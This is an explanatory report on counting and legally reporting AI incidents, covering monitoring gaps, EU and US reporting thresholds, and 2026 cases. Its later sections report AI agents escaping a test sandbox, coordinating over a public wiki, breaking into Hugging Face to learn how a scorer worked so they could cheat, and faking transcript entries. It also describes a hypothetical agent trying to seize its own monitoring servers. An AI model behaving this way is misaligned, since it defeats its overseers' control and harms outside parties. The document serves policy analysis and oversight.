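Even here, the denominator is partly a guess. No complete mileage figure existed for 2025, so Mengesha and colleagues scaled up the mileage of Waymo, the largest operator, using the midpoint between two estimates of its share of the industry (49% and 68%). The 2025 rate would be about 7.5 if the true share was 68%, and about 4.4 if it was 49%. Both are below 9.4, so the improvement is probably real. But it is an improvement in ordinary crashes, and the overall rate could fall even as the chance of the very worst crash rises, such as one caused by a software fault that affects a whole fleet at once.

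In medicine, it is unclear which denominator to use for a rate of harm. Santoro suggests three possibilities: every output of an AI system, every decision that a clinician makes with an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is running. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 such encounters, each with 200 outputs and five assisted decisions, and ten patients come to harm. The rate is one in 100 encounters, one in 500 decisions or one in 20,000 outputs. A vendor would presumably prefer to quote the rate per output, because it is the lowest. Most hospitals couldn't calculate the rate per decision, because their records don't mark which decisions involved AI.

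The rate of AI incidents in recruitment can't be calculated either, even though adoption is wide. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI shapes.

Mengesha and colleagues respond to these gaps by comparing trends instead of levels. If people report the same share of incidents in two years, dividing one year's figure by the other's cancels out that share. The comparison fails if the share changes, which is quite likely when public interest in AI is changing fast.

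### Incidents per unit of AI use

In their insurance report, Trout and colleagues try to measure an equivalent of crashes per mile for generative AI as a whole. Nobody has a full count of either failures or uses, so they built an index of each from public data for 2023 to 2025. For each index, they set every data series to 1 in 2023, or in its first available year, and averaged the series.

The incident index combines counts of generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database and lawsuits over such systems (173 lawsuits) with two parts drawn from disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, including banned accounts and content reported to the US centre for missing and exploited children. The usage index combines the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and what businesses spend on access to models. Business spending gets double weight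 because the other series mostly measure consumer use.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. The ratio of incidents to usage was 0.196, so incidents per unit of use had apparently fallen by just over 80% in two years. Trout and colleagues then recalculated the ratio with one or two series left out, and it fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception measured incidents using only the company disclosures, which have almost no data for 2023.

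These tests show the result doesn't depend on any single series. They can't detect a bias that most of the series share, and Trout and colleagues admit to several. Three yearly figures are too few to establish a trend statistically. Companies have reason to keep quiet about failures in business use. The incident index mixes actual harms, attempts that a developer blocked, and allegations in court. Increased public attention inflates the database's count, while people may stop reporting failures that have become routine. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting has a much larger effect.

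If the true rate of failure per use hadn't changed, the share of failures that people report would have had to fall about fivefold in two years to produce this result. That seems like a large drop, but it is conceivable for chatbot errors, which were news in 2023 and are now an everyday annoyance. The one comparison within a single company is also less encouraging. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%, compared with an average of 56% a year for the main ratio. The fall may be smaller because OpenAI became better at finding violations.

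The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in whether AI looks insurable, but the report openly describes the weaknesses of its index. I think the ratio is decent evidence that AI use has grown faster than publicly visible problems.

 It carries no information about the size of the losses, as Trout and colleagues point out.

### What developers can see for themselves

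Developers are better placed than newspapers to notice incidents because they can watch their systems directly. The best figures on how well this monitoring works come from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. Those records contained hundreds of thousands of incidents in services such as the one that gives businesses access to OpenAI's models.

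Engineers and customers, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of these incidents, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The generative AI services also had a higher rate of false alarms (11.0% compared with 3.8%). Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the services being new, with nearly half still in development or preview, and partly to engineers having adapted the monitors from other kinds of software.

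One monitor they reproduce raises an alert when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. This is a sensible way to catch an outage, but an agent that does something disastrous once in a million calls would never set it off. The disastrous call would probably count as a success, since the software returned an answer. Users were often the ones who reported bad answers.

Most of the incidents in this study were slow responses or failed deployments and did little harm to anyone outside the business. The 38.3% is also a share of only the incidents that somebody noticed, so we can't tell from it how many both the monitors and the people missed.

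Classifiers that read the content of conversations look for harm more directly, but they also struggle with rare events. Suppose one conversation in ten million is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of dangerous conversations while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. Reviewers would have to read about 10,000 false alarms for each real case. Raising the alert threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real cases. Sidhu and colleagues call the balance between sensitivity and the burden of alerts an open problem. Periodic log reviews can find patterns that build up over many conversations, and user reports can reveal harm that happened after a conversation ended.

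Sidhu and colleagues also compared the published safety policies of 11 developers. Six developers explicitly described channels for reporting problems, and six explicitly described monitoring their models' outputs. Only two, Microsoft and NVIDIA, described a way to trace what happens to outputs or applications downstream. Companies may do more than they publish, but a developer could easily miss a failure that appears only in a customer's product.

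### Logs for an event nobody expected

When somebody does notice a rare event, an investigator has to reconstruct it from the records the company kept. For the water utility, the investigator would need the instructions the agent received, the text it read, every command it issued, its permissions at the time and the exact version of the model. Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records, such as changes to the design after launch, the safeguards that were supposed to be in place, and who approved the agent's access. Without these, the investigator might learn that the agent could silence an alarm but not why it had been given that permission.

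A company can save storage by keeping a random 1% of its logs. This works well for common failures, since 10,000 occurrences would leave about 100 examples, but a failure that happens once has a 99% chance of leaving no record. Keeping only the conversations that a classifier flagged is better for known dangers, but it discards unknown kinds, which the classifier was never trained to flag. Short retention periods also erase evidence of harms that come to light months later.

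Keeping all records for a long time would make incidents easier to trace, but it would put users' privacy at risk. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and a complete archive would attract both thieves and governments. Sidhu and colleagues recommend informed consent or rigorous anonymisation, but they also cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data. They acknowledge that collecting less data can make an incident impossible to trace.

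A company could reduce the conflict by keeping records of an agent's commands and permissions longer than it keeps conversations, since those records are usually less intimate and often more useful after an accident. If someone reported a problem, the company would preserve the relevant conversations. This wouldn't help if nobody reported the harm until after the conversations were deleted. The utility and the developer might also each hold only half of the evidence, and Sidhu and colleagues note that the memory systems of current agents may not support an investigation when several agents interact.

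### Severe events that are probably missing

A completed disaster would easily pass most of the filters, but its precursors often wouldn't, especially when a safeguard worked. Mengesha and colleagues observe that failed attacks go unreported, and data on cyberattacks in general suggest how strong this effect can be. In two years of reports compiled by Verizon, a telecoms company, 28% and then 34% of recorded security incidents in the financial sector were confirmed data breaches. Among financial firms with at least 1,000 employees, the figures were 87% and 96%.

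Verizon's data surely understate how well large banks stop intruders. Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely that these firms handle failed attacks internally and call in the outside investigators who supply the data mainly after a breach. An analyst with only those records would know a fair amount about how attacks succeed but very little about how often they nearly succeed. For AI, the missing cases would include attempts from which analysts could learn which safeguard held and how many others had already failed.

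Failures in a developer's internal use are even more likely to go unrecorded. If an agent that writes code for its own developer deletes something important or gets round a restriction, there is no customer to complain and probably no journalist to hear of it. The developer controls every step from detection to disclosure. Only four of the 11 policies that Sidhu and colleagues examined explicitly described how staff could escalate concerns or blow the whistle. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), Sean McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, writes that after eight years companies and governments are still not sharing incidents as he had hoped. He adds that many companies do collect user complaints and bug reports, without calling them incidents. Internal failures matter for assessing rare, severe failures because a developer can give its newest model to its own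 staff, with wide permissions, before anyone outside has seen it.

Slow and diffuse harm is missing for a different reason. It often has no date and no identifiable event, and AIAAIC's definition of an incident begins with "a sudden known or unknown event". The databases contain only a handful of individual self-harm cases, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The estimate is rough, since it applies OpenAI's figures for its own users to every chatbot, but it would have to be too high by a factor of many thousands for the databases to be close to a full count.

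By the same estimate, the share of relevant conversations that went badly fell from about 60% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, while the number rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. For harms this private or widespread, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from the companies instead of incident reports. An office that ranks individual reports by severity may never see such a harm, however many cases there are.

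## What the law makes reportable

Developers can usually keep their internal failures private, but the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require them to report some. Each law sets a *reporting threshold*, which determines whether a company must report an event. Most thresholds depend on harm that has already happened.

### The EU's two duties

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants, scoring credit and dispatching ambulances. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must report every "serious incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these outcomes:

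- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the consolidated text as amended in July 2026, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if somebody died and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The report goes to a national authority or to the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Makers of medical devices, and some companies that already report under equivalent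 rules for their industry, need to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

It is unclear whether Article 73 binds anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but six days before that date an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force and postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

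According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the postponement covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act. The reporting duty in Article 73 falls under Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it may already apply. But the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk are in Chapter III, and until those rules apply, there may be no high-risk systems to report on. The duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

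The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on applying Article 73 but does not appear to have issued a final version. The draft leaves out the Act's other reporting duty, in Article 55, which matters most for the companies building the most capable models.

Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations to have. The provider must report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Omnibus did not postpone this duty, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with the same maximum fine as for Article 73.

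More exact deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs its safety chapter commits to sending a first report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
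- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm.

A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it reports without undue delay. The Commission has also published a form for these reports (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*).

The first reports may leave a lot unanswered. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

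### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

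- **Weights.** Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe.** Harm results from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

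SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Smaller frontier developers also have a duty to report, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined, up to $1 million per violation.

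New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sidhu and colleagues report that its final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Law | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline | Highest fine | In force in November 2026 |
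|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authority or AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the Code) | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days (24 hours to an authority if danger is imminent) | $1 million per violation | Yes |
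| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No, from January 2027 |

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models. In September 2026, the broadcaster CNA listed general laws that might apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. Neither rule would cover a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test if no data leaked and the discovery was not material to investors.

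### The wording that excludes near misses

The AI Act's definition excludes near misses because it covers only an incident that "leads to" serious harm. If an engineer cancels an agent's command to stop the pumps at a water utility before it causes any harm, the event falls outside the definition. The Commission's original 2021 proposal also covered incidents that "might have led or might lead" to such harm, but legislators deliberately removed those words.

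The word "irreversible" also excludes a lot. If the agent did stop the pumps and a town went without water for four days, the disruption would be serious but arguably reversible, because the water came back. The provider might still have to report the shutdown if it seriously damaged property, but it would have 15 days instead of two.

Article 73 applies to systems "placed on the Union market". Read literally, this excludes laboratory prototypes and tools that a company builds only for its own staff. Elsewhere, the Act extends the reporting duty to supervised trials in real-world conditions, such as a pilot project in a hospital, but not to ordinary tests on the developer's own computers.

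The need for a causal link raises a different problem when several AI systems interact. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the Commission's draft guidance assumes one system and one occurrence. One of its examples is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without explicit coordination. The Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" seems broad enough to include a chain of systems. But each provider reports only on its own system, and if trading by agents from five companies caused a market crash, each company could plausibly conclude that its agent had behaved normally.

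Article 55 relies on the same definition of a serious incident, so by itself it doesn't clearly cover near misses either. The Code of Practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone was injured. This is probably the most useful early trigger for reporting now in force, but companies can decline to sign the Code.

It is also debatable whether Article 55 covers a model that has never been released outside the company. The Act's duties apply to providers, who by definition put something on the market. However, one of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

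In California, the theft of a frontier model's weights is reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury," which excludes most thefts. A criminal group could copy a model and keep it for a year without causing a reportable incident. If the group then used the model to hurt someone, the developer wouldn't know it had anything to report until it discovered both the injury and its connection to the theft. The loss-of-control clause has the same limit, so it doesn't cover an agent that escapes onto the internet and moves through other companies' servers unless someone gets hurt.

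The deception clause is different because it requires no injury. It also doesn't require the developer to have released the model, so it can apply to internal use. However, each part of it excludes something:

- The model must deceive *the developer*. Lying to a customer or to a stranger's computer doesn't count, and an agent that openly ignores an instruction hasn't deceived anyone.
- Its purpose or effect must be to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. An agent that falsely claims to have finished a report may be deceptive without touching either.
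- The exemption for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit such deception. This is sensible, since researchers who study deception would otherwise have to report their successful experiments. A test of hacking skill has another purpose, so deception during such a test could still be reportable.
- The behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Somebody has to judge how a deleted log entry affects the chance of 50 deaths, and initially that person works for the developer.

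The last condition probably narrows the clause most. Two honest companies could observe the same behaviour and reach opposite conclusions, and a company that preferred not to report could usually find a credible argument for not doing so.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act was broader. It set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which is higher than California's in one respect. But it also counted the theft of model weights or a critical failure of controls as a safety incident if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of such harm. New York then adopted California's definition, which made the two states' rules more consistent but removed most of New York's coverage of events that come before any injury.

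### Five invented events

The hypothetical events below illustrate the differences. They all involve one frontier model, developed by a large company that sells it in Europe and the United States and has signed the Code of Practice.

- **A death.** Software that dispatches ambulances sends one to the wrong town, and the patient dies.
- **An outage.** An agent stops a water utility's pumps for four days. Nobody is hurt and the equipment survives.
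- **A theft.** Hackers copy the model's weights, and nobody knows of any harm that followed.
- **A break-in during a test.** In an internal test of hacking skill, an agent leaves the test environment and reads files on another company's server.
- **A blocked attempt.** An agent working inside the company tries to give itself control of the servers that run its own monitoring. A permission check refuses the request.

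| Event | EU, Article 73 (once it applies) | EU, Article 55 with the Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death | Yes, within 10 days | Yes, within 10 days | Probably not |
| An outage | Only if irreversible | Only if irreversible | No |
| A theft | No | Yes, within five days | No |
| A break-in during a test | No | Probably, within five days | Only under the deception clause |
| A blocked attempt | No | Probably not | Only under the deception clause |

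These answers follow the wording of the laws, and a court or regulator could interpret some of it differently. The fourth event somewhat resembles a real case, the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable in the EU but that future breaches may not be.

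The ambulance death is probably not reportable in California because one death is far below the catastrophic threshold, and a wrong address is unlikely to count as a loss of control. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, so leaving out ordinary fatal accidents fits its purpose. Leaving out the theft is much harder to justify on those grounds, because it may have the greatest potential harm of the five events. Nobody can recall a copied model or stop its new owner from removing the safeguards.

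The blocked attempt is the closest of the five to a precursor. Under the deception clause, the company would have to report it only if the agent had tried to mislead the company, for instance by forging a credential, and this demonstrated the required increase in risk. The same request made openly would probably not be reportable, although the servers would have been in equal danger if the permission check had failed.

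Some laws written for other purposes require reports before anyone is injured. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report any actively exploited vulnerability and any severe incident that affects a product's security. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These deadlines run from when the manufacturer has a reasonable degree of certainty, and fines go up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover. The law won't cover every AI incident, but it is a working example of a reporting duty triggered by a security failure instead of an injury.

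### Statements and proposals in autumn 2026

A series of incidents involving AI agents in the summer of 2026 led governments to announce or consider wider reporting duties. None of these had become a general law by late November.

On 4 October, US President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force later declared that reporting AI incidents and repairing the damage is a national security duty, not a voluntary step. The statement followed Anthropic's disclosure that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. Officials processed none of them. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays reports by Axios and Anadolu Agency, notes that nobody has specified how the government would monitor compliance or what sanctions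 it would impose.

The statement alone seems unlikely to create an enforceable duty, but companies may well comply anyway, since they have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the White House. The task force has 120 days from its creation, until early February 2027, to make recommendations to the president. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton is still considering recommending mandatory reporting.

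Members of Congress have proposed several reporting duties that would be legally binding:

- **Dangerous behaviour.** In June, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the House. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists its triggers, which include attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, the theft of model weights, and capabilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. Developers of models designated by the Department of Commerce would have seven days to report. For the most serious incidents, the department would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours. InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $2 million.
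- **Disclosure enforced by the Federal Trade Commission.** Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reports on a Senate measure that would give the consumer protection agency this role for certain AI companies.
- **Military suppliers.** Senate bill S. 5601 would require the Pentagon's largest AI contractors to report anything that poses an acute national security risk within 72 hours. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it covers companies with at least $100 million in defence AI contracts that also spend heavily on AI research or use a model from a company that does.

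Moran's bill relies least on harm as the trigger for reporting. As described, it would cover the theft in the table whether or not anyone was injured, and it would cover the blocked attempt because trying to evade oversight is enough. But any bill Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

A federal law could also reduce reporting. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes talks in the Senate about requiring developers to take reasonable precautions against harm. One version would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. If it blocked the incident-reporting requirements in California and New York, and Congress did not replace them, US developers would have to report less than they do now.

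Australia has not yet passed a law requiring companies to report AI security incidents, but its government has agreed to consider making them notify the authorities within fixed times. This was recommended by a review that followed an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits, and three other systems. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It also plans a new AI safety regulator, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian.

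In the Australian case, OpenAI reportedly learned of the June incident in August and told the government in mid-September. A 15-day limit that ran from discovery would have shortened the delay between discovery and reporting, but not the delay before discovery. Under such a limit, a company that monitors its agents poorly would have more time after an incident to report it.

### Should harm be the trigger?

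A harm-based trigger has the advantage that companies usually know when they have met it, because deaths and power cuts are public facts. Deciding whether an incident "could have caused a death" requires a judgement about what might have happened next. It may be unfair to fine a company 3% of its turnover because a regulator later reaches a different judgement.

Narrow triggers also keep the number of reports manageable. If the medical estimate of up to 300 near misses per harmful event also held for AI, a duty to report them all could multiply the number of reports by about 300. Companies afraid of a fine would probably also report many doubtful cases, and a small office might overlook the important report among them.

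The remaining worry is keeping the reports secret. A useful account of how an agent almost got past a safeguard is also useful to someone trying to get past it. It may contain trade secrets or customers' data, and each extra report is another document an intruder could steal from the regulator. SB 53 partly deals with this by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law, though that doesn't protect them from hackers.

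The main objection to harm-based triggers is that they take effect only after the disaster. Suppose that developers notice 30 serious precursors a year and that one precursor in 300 ends in a catastrophe. Over five years there would be 150 precursors, and the chance that none of them ends in a catastrophe is

(1 − 1/300)^150 ≈ 0.61

So an office that receives reports only of catastrophes has a 61% chance of receiving none in five years. An office that also receives reports of precursors would have 150 to study. The ratio of precursors to catastrophes is invented, but the second office's advantage grows as catastrophes become rarer and a harm-based trigger becomes less informative.

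*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It notes that the public learned of the summer's incidents from voluntary disclosures, independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies that the agents had breached, so the legal duties had done little to reveal them.

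The arguments for narrow reporting triggers are weaker against a short list of specific events than against a duty to report every near miss. Establishing that someone copied a model's weights without permission, or that an agent entered a computer system it had no authority to enter, is about as easy as establishing a death, and often easier than establishing that a chatbot caused one. Neither event requires a guess about what might have followed. Neither should happen often enough for the reports to overwhelm an office, and if they did, their frequency would itself be important information.

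Because a list misses unknown kinds of event, it makes sense to keep the existing harm triggers and add the listed events to them. Voluntary reports could cover everything else. CSET proposed in 2024 that voluntary reporting exist alongside mandatory reporting of certain incidents, and Wei and Heim also discuss mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate parts of a system. A company could then report a strange near miss that fits no clause, but would not be fined for failing to recognise one.

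Wider triggers are harder to enforce, however. If an AI system causes a death or cuts off a town's water, relatives, journalists and other authorities can see that something happened and ask why there was no report. But a log file and a few employees' accounts may be the only evidence that a permission check stopped an agent inside a developer's own network. A duty to report such events depends much more on the company's honesty and its staff's willingness to speak up.

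## Failures without a category, and their explanation afterwards

During an OpenAI safety test in July 2026, AI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The breach had no human attacker, and the hundreds of agents involved worked together although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. No standard type of incident fits all of this, and the OpenAI staff who saw early signs seem to have handled each one as a more ordinary problem.

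### The Hugging Face breach

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, with some safeguards switched off so that OpenAI could measure what the models could do. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | In a training run, an agent with an impossible task tries to get round its restrictions and fails |
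| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and sees forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders discover that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and they shut it down |
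| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI reveals more misbehaviour by agents, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence of the link and tells Hugging Face |
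| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face's statement of 16 July described an attack that an autonomous AI agent carried out from start to finish. OpenAI got in touch the next day but didn't yet know that the agents were its own. The alert of 19 July came from a separate episode inside OpenAI's systems. The connection emerged because both companies had kept records they could compare. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

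Other evidence was publicly visible. Between 11 May and 2 July, more than 3,000 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a notice board, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026). They made 14,666 edits. Four outside researchers later documented this activity, most of which took place before the Hugging Face break-in.

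### What the August reports found

OpenAI describes the breach as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some of the test's tasks were impossible, the models rarely gave up, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned work. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. That makes an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others:

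(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also looked back through its training records and found cases in which training had rewarded agents for getting answers by exploiting flaws in their environment. This behaviour had become more common as training went on.

The same day, the research nonprofit METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. It is based on six days at OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

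OpenAI and METR give different motives for the attack. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks online. METR found that the agents had already worked out a general way to produce correct answers within hours. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

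METR reports several limits to its investigation, which covered roughly one week in July. By agreement with OpenAI, it did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. The investigators could not run the main model, to which OpenAI had restricted access. They don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had faked as experiments. The fakes METR found were small and obvious, but it can't rule out subtler ones.

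The choice of transcripts also affects what the numbers mean. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they could not be used to work out how often agents declined to take part. The later, larger set covered nearly all the agents that had used the board. Over 90% of those active there in the hours before the attack joined in, but that rate applies only to agents already on the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in total, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of them.

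### How the law applied

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had told them about the breach before going public, and that Anthropic had done the same with the three break-ins by its own models that it had just disclosed (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission also received an incident report about the German wiki, though its spokesman didn't give the date. It received no formal report about a third episode, involving the RubyGems code library, but the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the Act leaves unclear how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. By mid-October the AI Office was investigating both companies, and lawyers disagreed about how broadly the Act applies (Constantin,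 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*).

California reached a different result. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. LawAI, a legal research institute, found the question "far from clear". The answer depends on the deception clause, the only one of the four clauses that requires no actual harm.

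The officials classified the event before the best evidence on that clause was public. That evidence came out 16 days after the hearing, when METR described the agents' attempts to falsify their transcripts. The clause might still not apply, because the agents were apparently trying to fool an automated scorer rather than a person, and somebody would have to show that this increased catastrophic risk.

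OpenAI has since asked California to amend the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposes that developers monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal fits what happened to Hugging Face, but it would fit poorly if agents damaged a public service without reading anything confidential, so a legislature that adopted it should probably add a broader provision.

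### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

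| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Did the victim notice by itself? | Yes | No |
| OpenAI knew of its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Delay between discovery and notice | None | At least 29 days |

OpenAI says it delayed because it wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It has since accepted that it should have shared early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Wanting to be accurate is understandable, but OpenAI could have sent the agency a short notice in August saying which server to check, and sent the analysis later. In July it had responded faster to a victim that had already gone public and was asking questions.

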